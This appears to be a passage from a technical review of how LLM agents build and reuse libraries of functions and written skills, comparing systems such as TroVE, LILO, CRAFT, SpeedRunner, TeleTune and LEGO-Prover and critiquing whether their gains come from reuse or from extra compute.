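Trimming accounts for much of the difference in size between TroVE's libraries and the baseline's. In a test on three datasets, it made the libraries 74% to 90% smaller and changed accuracy only slightly. Being able to import an existing function evidently also reduces the number of new ones. On the precalculus set, TroVE ended with 7 functions and the baseline with 36 without any trimming, since the set has 156 questions and the first trim comes at question 200.

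On TabMWP, WTQ and GQA, writing new functions for each question gave lower accuracy than using primitives alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the large number of functions confused the model. But this baseline handled each question independently, so the model never had the thousands of functions in its prompt. Writing a function and a solution together may have been harder than writing the solution alone.

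All the accuracy figures are the best of five runs, which probably inflates them a little. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the algebra questions five times, TroVE solved 23% to 24% of them, slightly below the 25% in the main results. TroVE's solutions were simpler (they had fewer operations) than solutions built from primitives on all the table and image datasets, but more complex on three of the seven mathematics subjects. These results also don't show whether the gains came from the library or from having three kinds of prompt, a question that later re-evaluations of TroVE address.

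### Checking solutions by hand

A small library might also make solutions easier for people to check. Wang and colleagues asked six people to judge whether each method's solutions to 100 WTQ questions were correct.

| Solutions written with | Correct judgements | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Primitives only | 77% | 25.5 seconds |
| New functions each time | 88% | 30.7 seconds |
| TroVE | 87% | 17.5 seconds |

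With TroVE, people were 31% faster than with primitives and 13% more accurate in relative terms, a gain of ten percentage points. Both methods that used functions improved accuracy by about the same amount, but only TroVE saved time, probably because a reader has to study a shared function only once, whereas a new function in every solution adds code to read.

The accuracy result is weaker than it looks. In the main experiment, about 80% of the solutions to WTQ questions were wrong. If the 100 questions were typical, someone who called every solution wrong would have been right about 80% of the time, which is better than people did with primitives. The time saving doesn't have this problem, but it was measured on only six people, whose speeds varied a good deal.

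### Naming functions in LILO

A short library doesn't help much if its function names are misleading. One of TroVE's mathematics functions, `calculate_remainder`, multiplies a list of numbers together before taking the remainder, which the name doesn't indicate. The problem is worse with Stitch, which names its functions only by number.

LILO combines a language model, a DreamCoder-style search and Stitch. In each round, OpenAI's Codex proposes up to 16 programs for a task from a prompt that contains the library, some solved tasks and a description of the new task. After the search adds its own solutions, Stitch compresses all the solutions, starting again from the base language each round. LILO needs no trimming rule because a poor function from an early round disappears unless the full set of solutions still justifies it.

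Finally, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 names and documents the new functions one by one. For each, the prompt contains the code and examples of tasks whose solutions use it. It also includes the names chosen so far, so later names can build on earlier ones. Here is a solution from the text-editing domain before and after naming, in a simplified notation:

```text
Task: if there is a consonant, replace it with p

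fn_43(word, 'p', not fn_42)
replace_substr(word, 'p', not vowel_regex)
```

The two lines do the same thing, but a model can use the second as a guide to new tasks much more easily.

Grand and colleagues tested LILO on text editing, questions about scenes of simple objects, and LOGO drawings. They ran each version three times. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved:

| Version | Text editing | Scenes | Drawings |
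|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model and named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| Language model and search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO, with search and named functions | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |
| DreamCoder with language | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |

Adding unnamed functions to the prompt lowered the language model's score in all three domains, by 23 points on text editing, 11 on drawings and 3 on scenes. Adding names and documentation recovered 10 points on text editing and 2 on scenes but none on drawings, so the model never did better than it did with no library.

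Full LILO has the highest average in every domain, but on text editing and scenes it leads a language model with search and no library by less than one point. On drawings it leads by 11 points, though its results there had a standard deviation of 22 points, so three runs are too few to be sure of the lead.

The evidence for the library's usefulness is stronger when a search program uses it. Grand and colleagues ran a plain search with the final libraries, using no language model or task descriptions. With LILO's library, the search solved 64.3% of text-editing tasks, 92.6% of scene tasks and 41.1% of drawing tasks. With only the base language, it solved 22.0%, 29.1% and 0.9%. Function names make no difference to a search program, so Stitch's functions were clearly useful, and the language model's difficulty was in using them.

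### Checking names and descriptions

Grand and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on drawings to errors in the documentation. The model named two polygon-drawing functions after how they work, by moving and turning repeatedly, instead of what they draw. Mistakes also spread because the model named functions in sequence. Its description of one function mentioned an angle that grows with each side, and it repeated this idea in describing later functions, where the idea was unclear or wrong.

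Running a function tests its code but not its description. One way to test both is to see whether another model can use the function given only the description. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into training. Its method, SMITH, trains a single 4-billion-parameter model to write functions and to use them. From four solved examples, the model writes a function and a *schema*, which lists the function's name, its parameters and their types. A recent copy of the model then tries to answer 16 new questions by calling the function. The reward for writing the function depends partly on how many of these answers are correct. When the model practises using functions, it sees only the schema, so a confusing schema leads to failed calls.

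The new questions are also harder than the four examples, so it is hard to solve them with a function that fits only the examples. The model solved about 80% of problems from ten kinds of reasoning task absent from its training, compared with 58% for the same model using a simpler tool-writing method without SMITH's training. That training changed the model's general ability to write and call functions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better descriptions.

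### Retrieving functions by similarity

TroVE's libraries are small enough to fit in a prompt in full. *CRAFT* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead builds libraries of hundreds of functions and retrieves a few for each problem.

CRAFT builds its library before the acting agent starts work. It samples training problems that differ as much as possible from those it already has, so that the functions cover a wide range. GPT-4 solves the problems, and CRAFT discards wrong solutions. GPT-4 then turns each remaining solution into a more general function, for example by replacing a specific object in an image question with a parameter. CRAFT then checks the functions and removes duplicates. Building all the libraries cost about $2,500. In both CRAFT and TroVE, each function begins as the solution to one problem, but CRAFT uses a separate process to generalize it.

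For a new problem, CRAFT first has the language model predict the name and description of a function that would help, then searches the library using these and the problem itself. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a question about the smallest number of actors in any film. The data come in a stem-and-leaf plot, which splits each number into tens and units. Searching only for similar questions might turn up functions about films or actors. A search that also uses the predicted name and description can find `find_lowest_number_in_stem_leaf`, the function the problem needs. In this example, a model without the library wrote code that crashed on an empty row of the plot, and the stored function avoided that error.

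Yuan and colleagues found that CRAFT's results kept improving as its library grew. Wang and colleagues came to a different view, and compared TroVE using GPT-4 with the published results for CRAFT:

| Dataset | Accuracy, CRAFT | Accuracy, TroVE | Library, CRAFT | Library, TroVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 68% | 72% | 282 | 16 |
| TabMWP | 88% | 92% | 181 | 38 |
| GQA | 45% | 44% | 525 | 8 |

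These figures show that a small library can do about as well as a large one. They are less reliable for ranking the two methods, because Wang and colleagues did not rerun CRAFT. Tam and colleagues later ran both methods on the same 4-billion-parameter model, after fixing faults in the code for each. On their ten unfamiliar kinds of problem, CRAFT solved 76.5%, TroVE 55.9%, and the model alone 55.7%. This result doesn't show that larger libraries are better, because CRAFT also learns from problems with known answers and TroVE doesn't use known answers.

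### When the agent has too many skills to choose from

By 2026, many agents could draw on hundreds or thousands of skills (written instructions that sometimes include code). The agent usually sees only each skill's name and short description at first, and opens the full text if the skill seems relevant. This keeps the prompt short, but the agent may never open the skill it needs.

In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured this on 82 tasks, each supplied with relevant skills. They left the tasks and relevant skills unchanged and added irrelevant skills from a public marketplace. The next table averages the results of three openly available models.

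| | No irrelevant skills | 1,000 irrelevant skills |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant skills the agent opened | 73.6% | 27.4% |
| Runs in which it opened no skill | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| Tasks solved within three attempts | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Without any skills, the models solved about 29% of the tasks, so the relevant skills added about 22 percentage points on their own but only 9 when mixed with a thousand others. How much the extra skills reduce success depends on how much an agent needs the relevant ones. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3% of the relevant skills with no others present and 30.9% with 1,000 others, but the share of tasks it solved fell only from 64.9% to 62.2%.

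The agents mostly opened no skill and seldom opened a wrong one. *Skill-Use* (2026) found the same with far smaller libraries. Going from one skill to ten caused most of the decline, and adding 20 more made little difference.

The models could still recognize most of the relevant skills. When Liu and colleagues asked them only to pick skills from the full list, without doing the task, the models picked 73.9% of the relevant ones. On ten of the tasks, replacing the details of the irrelevant skills with meaningless text of about the same length raised the share of relevant skills opened from 18.6% to 63.9%, so the length of the list wasn't the main problem. Hiding only the irrelevant skills' descriptions worked almost as well. Reading many plausible descriptions while trying to do a task seems to make agents overlook the relevant skills.

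Choosing skills before the task begins avoids much of this. Liu and colleagues tested several ways of selecting up to five skills in advance. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, letting a language model choose from the full list brought success back to 51.6% and cut the tokens processed per run from about 2 million to 550,000. With 10,000, the list was too long for this. The best method then was to have a language model write several search queries, retrieve candidates for each and choose among them. This method solved 50.4% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for a single similarity search, which can focus on one part of a task and miss skills the other parts need. Choosing in advance can also leave out a skill whose importance becomes clear only later.

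### Descriptions that distinguish similar skills

Similar skills cause a different kind of error. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), models always chose correctly from 20 clearly distinct skills, but accuracy fell by 18% to 30% when the 20 skills contained pairs of similar ones. A clear description can therefore become ambiguous when a similar skill is added.

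*Skill++* (2026) rewrites the name and description of each new skill before adding it to the library, and leaves earlier skills unchanged. It finds the most similar earlier skill and uses a language model to describe how the new one differs, making only claims that the new skill's full text supports. The model also adds a short list of related tasks that the skill does not cover. If the new name overlaps with an earlier one, the model makes the new name more specific.

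The main test used 198 queries, each needing three to five skills, and a library that grew from 27 skills to 731. With the full library, a language model found all the required skills for 36.4% of the queries using the original descriptions and 76.3% using rewritten ones. Growing the library hurt retrieval, since 62 of the 115 queries that worked when their skills were first added no longer worked by the end.

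In this test, though, the required skills kept their original descriptions, and *Skill++* rewrote only the similar skills added around them. The result is good evidence that careful descriptions stop new skills from displacing old ones, but weaker evidence that agents will find the rewritten skills when they need them.

### Merging skills in SkillComposer

Another way to deal with similar skills is to combine them. *SkillComposer* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to perform three operations on written skills. *Create* turns the record of one attempt at a task into a skill. *Merge* combines two similar skills into a more general one. *Improve* revises a skill after an agent has tried to use it.

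To build a library offline, SkillComposer creates one skill per task and then merges the most similar pairs. It compares names, descriptions and full texts separately and averages the three similarity scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75 would average about 0.82, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so it would merge the two skills. It keeps merging until no pair's average is above the threshold. Later, the system retrieves a few skills for each new task, and the agent picks one or none.

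Zhang and colleagues kept a merged skill as a training example for SkillComposer only if it raised the success rate on the two original tasks by an average of at least 40 percentage points over the skills it replaced. But when SkillComposer builds a library, it merges skills on similarity alone. It could therefore merge two refund skills, one for a shop and one for an airline, that look alike but depend on different rules.

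Merging skills as well as creating them raised the score from 73.8 to 77.5 in a test on customer-service conversations and from 58.5 to 59.0 on programming problems. Adding a step that improves existing skills then lowered both scores slightly, perhaps because it fits a skill more closely to the task that prompted the revision.

The finished offline library was less impressive. Zhang and colleagues tested it with two acting agents, models of 4 billion and 27 billion parameters:

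| Agent and tasks | No skills | Offline library | Skills revised during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, customer service | 79.5 | 81.0 | 84.8 |
| 4B, programming | 56.6 | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| 27B, customer service | 83.5 | 83.3 | 88.0 |
| 27B, programming | 79.7 | 78.0 | 83.1 |

The offline library did worse than using no skills in three of the four comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the programming library covered too little, since it came from only 500 problems in a different collection. That explanation doesn't account for the customer-service results, where the library came from the benchmark's own training tasks.

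The larger gains in the last column come from repeated attempts at the same task, not from reuse. The agent attempts a task, SkillComposer writes a skill from the attempt, and the agent tries the task again with that skill. This repeats for several rounds, with the skill revised each time, and the published score is from the best round. The gains show that notes from one attempt can help with the next attempt at the same task, but consolidation requires notes that help with other tasks.

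## Building skill libraries from agents' recorded actions

ReGAL and Librarian start from short programs that already solve their tasks. An agent that plays a game or uses a website usually leaves a *trajectory* instead, a record of what it observed, what it did and what happened. SkillComposer turns such records into written skills one at a time, while other systems use them to write code or compare many episodes.

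Trajectories are harder to learn from than programs. A Crafter episode can contain 2,000 actions, so a prompt may not fit ten episodes, or even one. The useful actions are mixed with misclicks, waits and repeated attempts, and many episodes end in failure. The consolidation step may also be unable to rerun the task, and rerunning is the main check that ReGAL and Librarian rely on. ReGAL can rerun a date script as often as necessary, but an agent that has refunded a customer can't handle the same case again with a different function.

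### Testing new functions by repeating the task

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, present Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which writes functions for agents that use websites. Tasks arrive one at a time, without correct answers. After each episode, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, and ASI learns only from the episodes that this judge accepts. It removes actions that caused errors and shortens the agent's notes on each step from about 88 tokens to 13. A language model then writes Python functions that could replace parts of the record. In one example, the agent searches a shop's reviews for the word "satisfied" and reports the answer, 2. In simplified form, the rewriting looks like this:

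```python
# Recorded actions
click('Marketing')
click('All Reviews')
fill(757, 'satisfied')
click('Search')
send_msg_to_user('2')

# Rewritten with two new functions
open_marketing_reviews()
search_reviews(757, 'Search', 'satisfied')
```

ASI leaves the final message out of the rewritten version, because otherwise the replay would end with the right answer even if both functions were broken. ASI runs this shortened version on the website and lets the agent finish the task from there. It then stores the new functions that the replay called, provided that there was at least one, every function call changed the page, and the judge accepts the result.

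New functions passed this strict check only 15.6% of the time. However, like Voyager's check, it only shows that a function works on the task it came from. The check also needs a website that ASI can safely use twice.

Wang and colleagues tested ASI on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated shopping, forum, software and map sites, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every role. The agent completed 32.7% of tasks without learning and 40.4% with ASI. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), an earlier method that stores written procedures without testing them, reached 36.3%. In a further test, an agent that could read ASI's verified functions but not call them scored 4.2 points higher than with unverified written procedures and 3.7 points lower than with full ASI, so verifying the functions and being able to call them both seem to matter.

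In *SkillAny*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) reran ASI and AWM with GPT-4.1. ASI again completed more tasks than an agent with no learning (32.9% compared with 28.1%), but AWM did not help. Their own method, which keeps ASI's replay check, completed about 37.5%. It cuts successful records into short overlapping segments, turns the reusable ones into functions, and searches for suitable functions at every step of a new task.

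### SpeedRunner's coding agent

ASI writes functions from one episode at a time, although it can refine them when it moves to a new website. Huang and colleagues designed SpeedRunner to compare many episodes and to work without replay, since its tasks never return. SpeedRunner alternates between acting and consolidating, as DreamCoder does:

```text
library = empty
history = empty

repeat 20 times:
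    wake:
        draw 10 tasks
        the acting agent attempts each task once, using the library
        add the 10 records to history, with the library version they used
    sleep:
        the coding agent examines history and edits the library

return library
```

The sleep step is a function $g$ that takes the library $L$ and the history $H$ and produces a new library:

$$L \leftarrow g(L, H)$$

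The history includes failed episodes and all earlier versions of the library. The coding agent can write short programs to search the records and count events, so it doesn't need to read the history from beginning to end. It can also check whether a function did better or worse after an edit. For each function call, the record lists the basic actions carried out and their results, which helps the coding agent find functions that fail without producing an error.

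The coding agent can add, rewrite and delete functions, and it labels each one public or private. The acting agent sees only the public functions, which can call the private ones. This keeps the acting agent's list of choices short while letting the library have several layers.

### Repairing a travel function

In Crafter, the library contained `travel_to_visible_resource`, which takes the acting agent to a target such as wood or a cow. The acting agent can see only the 9 × 9 squares around it, and the function kept returning `not_found`. The coding agent listed these failures with their targets, then counted the calls to the function in each batch of ten episodes. In later rounds, the acting agent called it 116 to 250 times per batch.

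The coding agent concluded that the fault wasn't in the walking. The targets were simply out of view. It added a function called `_bounded_exploration`, which searches the surrounding area before giving up. In Python, the query and the repair could look like this:

```python
# Count the failed calls in the latest batch, by target
failures = Counter(
    call.target
    for episode in latest_batch
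    for call in episode.calls
    if call.name == "travel_to_visible_resource"
    and call.result == "not_found"
)

# Revised function
def travel_to_visible_resource(target):
    place = find_in_view(target)
    if place is None:
        place = _bounded_exploration(target)    # new: look around first
    if place is None:
        return "not_found"
    return walk_to(place)
```

A pattern of failures prompted this repair. A consolidation step that uses only successful solutions, as DreamCoder's does, would have missed that pattern. Huang and colleagues do not separately report how much the repair improved the agent's score.

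Stored records can also make up for some of the missing reruns. BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions such as "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball". The agent has to pick up the ball first, although the box comes first in the sentence. The coding agent wrote a function to work out the order and tested it on instructions from past episodes, which was possible because the function only reads text. A new movement function is harder to test this way because the records don't contain the results of moves the agent never made.

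### Results in three environments

Each SpeedRunner run had 200 training episodes and used GPT-5.4-mini for both roles. Every 50 episodes, Huang and colleagues tested the current library on 30 held-out episodes. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

The researchers compared SpeedRunner with an agent that learned nothing between episodes, an agent whose prompt received updated written advice after each batch, and ASI. In Crafter, they also included their own adaptation of Voyager. They ran ASI without its replay check because repeating a task would have broken the rule that each task appears only once.

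In BabyAI, SpeedRunner completed nearly all tasks, while the agent without learning completed about 67% and used about eight times as many output tokens. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, SpeedRunner tied with written advice and did much better than ASI. It also had the best average in Crafter, though every method unlocked less than 30% of the achievements. Its final output in Crafter was less than a third of that of ASI or written advice. SpeedRunner saves tokens because its functions handle large parts of an episode, so the acting agent can often finish with one or two calls.

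The Crafter comparison favours SpeedRunner because ASI, Voyager and the written-advice method all reached the limit on how much text the model could process, after which their consolidation steps changed nothing. Their lower scores may therefore reflect difficulty with long inputs more than the quality of the functions they could write.

Removing ASI's replay check also put it at a disadvantage. When Huang and colleagues restored the check for the electrical circuit tasks, one of the two ScienceWorld task families, ASI's average success rate rose, especially early in training. SpeedRunner still had a higher average at the end and used about 65% fewer output tokens. Huang and colleagues report no such test for BabyAI or Crafter.

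### Does the cost include consolidation?

A library that saves tokens during tasks could still cost more overall if writing it is expensive. Huang and colleagues calculate the cost of an episode as

$$\text{cost} = p_{\text{in}} N_{\text{new}} + p_{\text{cache}} N_{\text{cached}} + p_{\text{out}} N_{\text{out}}$$

The three $N$ terms count new input tokens, input tokens the provider has stored from earlier calls, and output tokens. The $p$ terms are the corresponding prices, which for GPT-5.4-mini were 0.75, 0.075 and 4.50 dollars per million tokens.

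These counts include the consolidation step, with each round's total divided among the ten episodes in its batch. SpeedRunner's counts were still significantly lower than every baseline's in all three environments. The paper also reports output tokens separately but doesn't specify whether those include the coding agent's. The reduction to an eighth in BabyAI is one of these output-token figures, so it may reflect only the acting agent's savings.

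### How the libraries were organized

Huang and colleagues drew a *call graph* for each final library, with a link from each function to every other function it calls. *Depth* is the length of the longest chain of calls. *Density* is the number of links divided by the number there would be if every function called every other function.

| Environment | Method | Functions | Maximum depth | Density |
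|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | ASI | 33.7 | 1.7 | 0.030 |
| Crafter | Voyager | 1,077 | 5.7 | 0.0005 |
| Crafter | SpeedRunner | 22.3 | 8.7 | 0.149 |
| ScienceWorld, electricity | ASI | 73.0 | 2.0 | 0.017 |
| ScienceWorld, electricity | SpeedRunner | 30.7 | 5.7 | 0.069 |
| ScienceWorld, classification | ASI | 56.7 | 1.3 | 0.015 |
| ScienceWorld, classification | SpeedRunner | 30.0 | 6.0 | 0.064 |
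| BabyAI | ASI | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.018 |
| BabyAI | SpeedRunner | 5.7 | 2.3 | 0.206 |

SpeedRunner's libraries were smaller and deeper than ASI's in every case. Density exaggerates the contrast because it falls as a library grows, even if each function makes the same number of calls. In Crafter, SpeedRunner's density is about 300 times Voyager's, but its functions make only about six times as many calls each. Multiplying density by the number of other functions gives roughly three calls per function for SpeedRunner and half a call for Voyager.

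In one test by Huang and colleagues, hiding functions did not fix a badly organized library. They took one of Voyager's Crafter libraries, which had 909 functions, and showed the acting agent only the newest 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800. None of these versions did noticeably better than having no library. The test used a single run, but it suggests that the number of functions shown was not Voyager's only problem there.

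### Removing parts of SpeedRunner

Huang and colleagues tested SpeedRunner in BabyAI with three parts removed, one at a time. One version used a prompt like ASI's, which asks for summaries of observed behaviour instead of functions that solve the task. Another showed the acting agent every function, including the private ones. The last version could not run code to analyse records and had to read them in its prompt. Each change lowered the success rate slightly, raised token use and made results less stable. Removing code execution increased token use the most.

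Removing code execution in the other environments raised token use in all of them but did not always lower the success rate. On ScienceWorld's classification tasks, where the agent has to find an object of a given kind, the version without code execution did better than the full version. It kept a list of specific mistakes to avoid, such as treating a painting of a bee as an animal, while the full version wrote more general rules for interpreting object names.

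### Editing the library as tasks change

In another experiment, the agent trained on 200 electricity tasks and then moved on to classification with the same library. SpeedRunner finished with about 40 functions and ASI with about 160. Editing kept SpeedRunner's library cheap to use. When the agent returned to electricity, SpeedRunner's cost was 27.1% lower than before the switch, though its success rate was also 3.3 percentage points lower. With ASI, which only added functions in this experiment, the success rate rose by 4.4 points and the cost by 40.6%.

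The results also depend on the model. With Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 27B, SpeedRunner still used the fewest output tokens, but written advice gave a significantly higher success rate with Gemini in all three environments and with Qwen in ScienceWorld. In Crafter, SpeedRunner cut the number of calls to Gemini by 94%. Huang and colleagues suggest that SpeedRunner left too many decisions to fixed code, giving a capable model fewer chances to react to events.

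In *Act More, Decide Less*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) also write functions from recorded actions, but they use them only to train the acting model and then discard them. The functions show the model which actions it can safely carry out together before it looks at the environment again.

### Learning from records without goals

ASI and SpeedRunner use recordings in which the agent's task is known. Logs of people using software usually lack this information, and one log may mix several tasks. *TeleTune* (Chen, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of written guidance from such logs. It contains *workflows*, which give the steps of a common procedure, and *skills*, which here are short rules for single decisions.

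A language model first infers a goal from each record. It then goes through the record and predicts each action from the goal, the library and the actions so far. When a prediction is wrong, TeleTune substitutes the recorded action and continues, so one mistake doesn't spoil the later predictions. The score for a record $\tau$ and library $\mathcal{M}$ is the share of correct predictions:

$$Q(\tau, \mathcal{M}) = \frac{1}{|S_\tau|} \sum_{t \in S_\tau} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}_t = a_t]$$

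$S_\tau$ is the set of steps that TeleTune can score, $a_t$ is the recorded action and $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted action. The bold 1 equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. The model examines the first error in each record and proposes edits to the library. TeleTune keeps the edits only if they raise the average score on a separate set of records.

In one record, a person filtering a list left the "assigned to" field empty and ran the filter, but the model predicted that they would enter a name. TeleTune added a rule to run the filter instead of guessing a value when the necessary one is missing.

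For each new task, the acting agent receives the library and up to eight recorded demonstrations that match parts of the task. Chen and colleagues tested this on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in business software, and on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live public websites. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed, averaged over three runs:

| Method | WorkArena, simple tasks | WorkArena, combined tasks | Online-Mind2Web |
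|---|---|---|---|
| No past records | 45.6 | 48.0 | 63.9 |
| Eight random demonstrations | 65.1 | 54.2 | 72.9 |
| AWM | 75.7 | 51.9 | 71.9 |
| AWM and random demonstrations | 80.3 | 60.4 | 70.2 |
| TeleTune | 92.3 | 61.8 | 80.6 |

On the simple WorkArena tasks, the library raised success from 65.1% to 83.7% when the demonstrations were random. Choosing better demonstrations added another 8.6 points. The gain over the best alternative was much smaller on the combined tasks. TeleTune also worked well with Qwen 3.6, but with Mistral 3.5 it did about as well as the best alternative.

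Predicting actions is an indirect test, because a person may have chosen one of several routes that work, and the score counts the others as mistakes. In one run on the simple tasks, Chen and colleagues also tested four versions of the library on live tasks. Versions with higher prediction scores also had higher success rates, which ranged from 74.1% to 92.3%. This is encouraging, but four versions from one run are a small sample.

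The records were also cleaner than ordinary logs, because the WorkArena records came from successful scripted solutions and the Mind2Web records came from people carrying out tasks for a dataset. To imitate interruptions, Chen and colleagues inserted pieces of other tasks into the WorkArena records. At the highest level of interruption, TeleTune still averaged a 68.5% success rate across both kinds of task, 6.3 points more than the best alternative. AWM's success rate on simple tasks fell by 26.4 points.

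Building the library for the simple tasks took about 174 million tokens, and Chen and colleagues estimate that testing the same edits on live tasks would have taken 16 times as many. Using the library also increases token use, because the agent has to process it at every step. TeleTune used about 637,000 input tokens per simple task, compared with 343,000 to 386,000 for the other methods. SpeedRunner's code had the opposite effect, because one function call replaces several decisions that an agent following written guidance would still have to make.

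### Strong models writing skills for weaker agents

*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents BrowserBC, a system that also turns people's browsing records into written skills. It removes misclicks and waiting time, then divides each record into meaningful parts. A language model writes a card for each skill, with the steps, the conditions for using it, the signs of success and ways to recover from common failures. The cards leave out screen positions and other details that may change when a website does. BrowserBC merges cards that describe the same procedure and links related ones.

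When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and used the cards, its success rate rose from 60.5% to 81.4% on 258 difficult WebArena tasks and from 32.9% to 68.4% on ClawBench, which has 152 tasks on live websites. Jiang and colleagues removed answers from the cards, but a card made from the record of a very similar task would still contain much of the solution. The gains therefore depend partly on how closely the recorded tasks resembled the test tasks.

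They then varied which model wrote the cards and which used them, on 30 WebArena tasks that only required reading information. Cards by Sonnet 4.6 raised the success rates of a large and a small agent by at least 20 percentage points each, whereas cards by Qwen 3.7 Plus helped only slightly. With Sonnet's cards, the small agent completed 77% of the tasks and the large one 80%, a difference of one task. An organization could therefore pay for a strong model once, during consolidation, and use a cheaper one for everyday tasks. The exact gap between the agents is uncertain because the sample is small.

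The agents did best when they could depart from the retrieved skill. When Jiang and colleagues made the agent follow the skill even if the current page required a different action, success on the WebArena tasks fell from 81.4% to 77.5%.

### Reviewing past sessions in a commercial product

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced "dreaming," a feature of Claude Managed Agents, its service for running AI agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), a scheduled process reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and reorganizes the memories for later use. It can compare sessions from several agents. Developers can let it update the memories automatically or review its changes first.

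The feature launched as a research preview. Its documented output is a revised set of memories, so it is closer to TeleTune's written guidance than to SpeedRunner's library of functions. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a customer that uses the agents for legal work. The announcement doesn't include the original completion rate or the number of tasks, so the figure isn't enough to predict how much the feature would help elsewhere.

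## Whether the gains come from reusing the library

A system with a library may do better than one without for three reasons. Its solutions may reuse functions from earlier tasks. Writing a function may help with the task at hand by splitting it into simpler parts, even if no later solution calls the function. Or the system may make more attempts at each task. TroVE samples 15 programs for every question, so it would probably beat a baseline that samples one even if its library were empty.

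### Telling reuse from extra attempts

To separate these explanations, researchers can compare four versions of the same system:

| Version | Computation | Writes functions | Shares them between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One attempt per task | No | No |
| B | Same as the full system | No | No |
| C | Same as the full system | Yes | No |
| D (the full system) | Full | Yes | Yes |

If each letter also stands for that version's score, the total gain is

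$$D - A = (B - A) + (C - B) + (D - C)$$

The first term is the effect of extra attempts, the second the effect of writing functions, and the third the effect of reuse. Comparing D with A gives only their sum. The split is approximate because the effects may interact, for example if a library makes each extra attempt more useful.

Researchers can also count reuse directly. A function that appears in three solutions has one original use and two reuses. A count of zero rules out direct reuse, but the model may still have learned something from reading a stored function, and D − C includes that indirect benefit. A high count doesn't prove that reuse caused the gains, since the model might have solved the same tasks without the function. A convincing case for reuse therefore needs both the count and D − C.

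A fair compute budget also has to include consolidation. Suppose that building a library takes as much compute as 300 attempts, and that the acting agent then makes one attempt at each task. To match that total, the baseline should get 2.5 attempts per task if there are 200 tasks, but only 1.1 if there are 3,000. The same library could therefore do worse than the baseline with 200 tasks and better with 3,000.

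### LEGO-Prover's 20,000 lemmas

LEGO-Prover (2023) turns mathematical proofs written in English into formal proofs that a computer can check. Its library consists of *lemmas*, smaller proved statements that a longer proof can use, much as a program calls a helper function. The program Isabelle checks every lemma and proof. The test problems come from miniF2F, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics.

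LEGO-Prover runs two kinds of process at the same time. The proving process breaks an English proof into steps and proposes lemmas that might help. It then retrieves related lemmas from the library, writes a formal proof and sends it to Isabelle. If Isabelle rejects the proof, the process returns to the problem later, up to 100 times. The other process tries to prove the proposed lemmas and rewrites existing ones to make them more useful. This second process is separate from solving but not offline, because it runs during proving and works with problems that are still unsolved.

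Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked whether LEGO-Prover's proofs reused any lemmas. The system had produced over 20,000 lemmas in four runs. The published logs cover the final attempt at each solved problem, 495 in all, and the prompts for those attempts contained only 1,233 lemmas. One lemma appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. To allow for small edits, they also searched for the lemmas' names alone. Six names appeared in two solutions each, and none appeared in three.

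These logs don't rule out less direct kinds of reuse. A proof might borrow an idea from a lemma without copying it, or the developing process might build new lemmas from old ones. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore gave each problem its own library, which corresponds to version C. In two trials on 12 problems, with 50 attempts at each, this version solved only one problem fewer than the full system. The lemmas that might explain the difference were elementary, such as the fact that a square is never negative. A library has few opportunities to help across only 12 problems, so this result is weaker evidence than the counts from the full logs.

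Berlot-Attwell and colleagues proposed that LEGO-Prover gains from correcting its own mistakes. When Isabelle rejects a lemma, the developing process can try to prove it again. This retry is extra work on the problem that does not count as another attempt.

### LEGO-Prover at equal cost

A year later, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) measured the cost of that extra work in *LLM Library Learning Fails*. Their baseline was Draft-Sketch-Prove, which translates the English proof directly into a formal one and fills the gaps with automatic methods. Earlier comparisons gave both systems the same number of proof attempts but left out the cost of the developing process. In the new experiments, eight developing processes ran alongside three proving processes. Each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much as a baseline attempt with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o, and 14 times as much with o3-mini.

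The table shows the percentage of problems each system solved, averaged over three runs. The last column stops LEGO-Prover once it has spent as much as the baseline:

| Model and share of the test problems | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
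| GPT-4o, 5% | 25.0 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| o3-mini, 5% | 19.4 | 36.1 | 19.4 |

With equal attempts, LEGO-Prover led in five of the six comparisons. With equal cost, its only remaining lead was 0.7 percentage points.

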